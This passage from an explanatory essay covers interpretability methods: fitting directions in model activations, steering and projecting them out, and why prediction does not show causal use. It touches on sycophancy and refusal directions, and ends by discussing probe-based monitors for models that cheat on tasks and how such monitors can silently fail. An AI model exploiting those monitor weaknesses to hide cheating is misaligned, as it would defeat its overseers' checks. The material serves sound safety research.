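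For a behavioural state, the random network would process the trained model's transcripts, with the same labels. If its activations separated giving in from holding firm nearly as well as the trained model's, most of the signal would be available from the text. The trained model might still use that signal, so a comparison with random networks can't settle whether a direction affects behaviour.

### Four kinds of failure

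*Dead Salmons* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can go wrong. The examples here apply them to directions.

| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The direction fits chance patterns, or the best of 60 layers is lucky | Held-out cases, more data, correction for the number of tests |
| Misspecification | The behaviour doesn't lie along any single direction | Reporting how much the best direction leaves unexplained |
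| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | More varied interventions, or reporting all the explanations |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | A high AUROC is the only evidence that the model uses the direction | Random networks and causal tests |

Held-out data and pre-registration mainly address estimation error. The researchers regard non-identifiability as the deepest problem, because a larger sample doesn't remove it. Jalal-Kamali's two regression directions are a mild case of non-identifiability, since they were dissimilar but ranked prompts about equally well.

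### Adding, subtracting and projecting out

A causal test changes the activations and measures what happens to behaviour. If w has length 1 and α is the strength of the change, the three usual interventions are:

- adding the direction: h′ = h + αw
- subtracting it: h′ = h − αw
- projecting it out: h′ = h − (w · h)w

If w = (0.6, 0.8), an activation at (5, 10) scores 11 along w and one at (5, 0) scores 3. Subtracting 11w from both lowers each score by 11, to 0 and −8. Projecting out w lowers the first score by 11 and the second by 3, so both become 0 and later layers can't use the difference along w. Adding or subtracting a multiple of w tests whether moving activations along w is enough to change behaviour, while projecting out w tests whether the behaviour depends on differences along it.

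Pushing a model's activations along a direction can change its behaviour just by disturbing the model. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model's stories towards or away from social events. Steering along a random direction lowered the measured rate of these events by 6.6 percentage points. Relative to that control, the fitted direction raised the rate by 23.7 points when steering towards social events and lowered it by 17.8 points when steering away. Without the control, the upward effect would have looked smaller and the downward effect larger.

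Another check is whether pushing activations in opposite ways along a direction has opposite effects. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a refusal direction controlled refusals, but a direction that predicted correct answers had similar effects whichever way the researchers pushed. Those effects depended mainly on the size of the push. The gap between prediction and control was even clearer in Modgil's exploratory work on fluid flow, where a direction predicted one property almost perfectly but pushing along it changed nothing.

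### Directions that steer but fail on removal

In 2026, an independent researcher compared detection, steering and removal for refusal and sycophancy in four model families. The researcher fitted directions by difference in means and by logistic regression, and reported held-out AUROCs of at least 0.91. Subtracting any of the directions reduced the behaviour, with larger doses having larger effects. Projecting them out gave mixed results:

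| Model and behaviour | Difference in means removed | Logistic regression direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Behaviour fell | Behaviour fell |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Behaviour rose by 3 points | Behaviour fell |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Behaviour fell | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Removal failed | Removal failed at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

The Mistral difference in means is a weak example because the researcher's table lists its AUROC as 0.49, which contradicts the general claim of 0.91. The Gemma and Llama results are more informative. Neither fitting method was reliably better, and the detection and steering results did not show which directions would fail.

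The researcher's explanation is that the difference in means can combine the behaviour with a confound. In the earlier example, the behaviour separated the groups by 1 standard deviation and the confound separated them by 2, so projecting out the fitted direction leaves 80% of any variation along the behaviour's own direction. For Gemma-2, the researcher removed the largest source of variation within the groups before fitting, and projecting out the new direction then reduced refusals by 17 points.

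The researcher then proposed using the original difference in means if the two versions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80, and the corrected one otherwise. In 22 test cases, this rule found a direction whose removal worked in all 17 cases where one existed, and flagged the other five. But the researcher chose the cutoff using the same cases, so this is an in-sample result.

### Why a failed removal doesn't prove disuse

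*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that removing one direction often leaves the information in place. Suppose an activation contains the same value y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first coordinate. Projecting out that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. The model's performance collapses if it was using the first coordinate and doesn't change if it was using the second, so neither result shows whether the model needs y.

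Jiang tested this in small sequence models trained on three tasks, including tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. After removing the probe's direction from the activations, Jiang fitted a new probe to what remained. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

The way a direction is fitted affects what removing it does. In the (y, y) example, the difference in means points along (1, 1), so projecting it out removes both copies. Removing a difference in means makes the two groups' averages equal on the data used for fitting, but removing a probe's direction may not. Even when the averages are equal, the information can remain in variation within the groups, in a nonlinear form or in another part of the network.

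*Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example of that last possibility. Two units, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit alone doesn't change the output, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Switching off both does change the output, as does setting A to 1 when the input is 0. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives a similar reason for preferring steering to removal when several features carry the same behaviour, but acknowledges that steering can push activations outside their normal range.

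Jiang's stronger test removes a direction, fits a new probe, removes that probe's direction, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance or the budget runs out. It then deletes all those directions at once. On two of the tasks, deleting one direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set removed 78% to 98% of the models' above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and model. Deleting random sets of directions of the same size removed at most 3.9%.

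In one run, the new probe's score fell to 0.514 (chance is 0.5), but the model still solved the task well. This is the study's best evidence that a model did not need a readable signal at a particular layer.

The stronger test is drastic, since it often deleted nearly 100 of 128 dimensions. The random sets matched the number of dimensions but not necessarily the amount of variance removed, so they may be too weak a control. In larger pretrained models, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before the budget ran out. Jiang's results show that when removing a direction has no effect on behavior, this is weak evidence of disuse unless a refitted probe also fails, though they don't show that language models use every such direction. The two null ablations in the capitulation study by Aamir and Bin Adil are weak evidence for the same reason.

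A direction that predicts truth well can also have only a partial effect on the model's answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth direction in Gemma-2-9B with an AUROC of 0.98. Projecting it out changed 18% of the model's true-or-false answers. They then split the activations into sparse-autoencoder features and removed 16 at a time. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the direction changed about 7% of answers, while removing 16 that were aligned with it and also strongly affected the output changed 12%. Removing random features changed under 1%. Removing the more influential set mostly turned "true" into "false" and did not make the answers more accurate, so it changed the model's behaviour without affecting its honesty.

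### A readable direction that didn't steer choices

People tend to take more risks after a paper loss than after a settled one. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for this distinction in Gemma 3 4B. They fitted a difference in means at layer 18 using 756 pairs of prompts. The resulting direction scored the settled version higher in 91% of 756 held-out pairs, and in 81% of the 324 pairs that asked the model to place a bet or choose an investment risk.

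They then pushed the activations along this direction while the model chose how much to wager, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the wager was zero at every strength of push. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they pushed towards settled outcomes and by 12 francs when they pushed the other way. Within matched pairs, the difference in scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the difference in wagers.

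Walsh and Barkett argue that if the push had merely been too weak, pushing in opposite directions should still have had opposite effects, but this isn't convincing because noise could hide a small effect both ways. They also tested only one layer, pushed only at the last token, and gave no confidence intervals. When the model had to label scenarios as "settled" or "on paper", a similar direction did have a small effect. The share labelled "settled" rose from 14% to 20% with a push one way and fell to 12% with a push the other. The study therefore shows that this intervention didn't control risk-taking in this model, though another intervention might.

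The direction may also have had little to control. When Walsh and Barkett tested 25 models without steering, the pooled responses did not follow the human pattern. A direction can clearly represent a distinction in the prompt even if that distinction has no consistent effect on the answer.

### Registering a causal prediction

Researchers can pre-register causal claims and test them on held-out prompts, as they can with an AUROC. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied five models that sometimes write a wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a calculation. They used one set of cases to find a direction for the minus sign and the layers that write it, then froze their predictions and pass marks before scoring new cases. Of the 29 predictions, 23 passed.

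Subtracting the direction changed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in Llama-3.3-70B on held-out calculus problems. In Phi-4, it changed fewer than 5% on either kind of problem, as predicted. Subtracting a random direction of the same size changed 1 of 923 signs across the discovery and held-out cases.

In a test on correct answers from Llama's determinant calculations, subtracting the direction broke 131 of 138 minus signs and none of 72 plus signs. The direction therefore represents the minus sign, not the mistake. A researcher who had tested it only on wrong minus signs could have concluded that subtracting it repairs errors.

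Besides the items in the sample plan for the cheating study, a registration for such a test should fix the strength of the intervention, a limit on garbled output and a set of control directions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) is a useful example. It fixed the main strength in advance and used an exact binomial test to compare the real direction with a random one and one fitted to shuffled labels. Suppose that only one of two directions, the real one or a control, has the predicted effect on each of 20 questions, and that it is the real one on 15 of them. If both were equally likely to have the effect, the chance of a result at least that good would be about 2%.

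Causal tests may need more cases than estimating an AUROC does. In the cheating study, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the cheating rate from 50% to 40% would require about 390 tasks per condition if the two conditions used independent sets of tasks. Using the same tasks in both would usually require fewer.

The claim that a model doesn't use some information is harder to test. The researcher would have to define in advance how small an effect counts as negligible, collect enough cases to rule out a larger effect, and show that new probes can't read the information after it has been removed.

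### When prediction is enough

A direction only has to predict cheating to be useful as a monitor. If it reliably ranks cheating transcripts above honest ones in the data a company will see, the company can use it to select transcripts for review, even if the direction has no effect on cheating. It also doesn't matter whether training created the signal, although if it didn't, a text classifier might do the same job more simply.

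A monitor that relies on a direction that follows a confound can stop working without warning when the data or the model changes. Scoring the monitor on fresh labelled cases after each change tests for this directly. Removing the direction to see whether the model's behaviour changes is a less direct test. A direction that the model uses today may lose its role after further training, and removing a useful direction may have no effect because other parts of the network carry the same information. A company that wants to prevent cheating by removing the direction does need a causal test, because even a perfect monitor may follow something that doesn't influence the behaviour.
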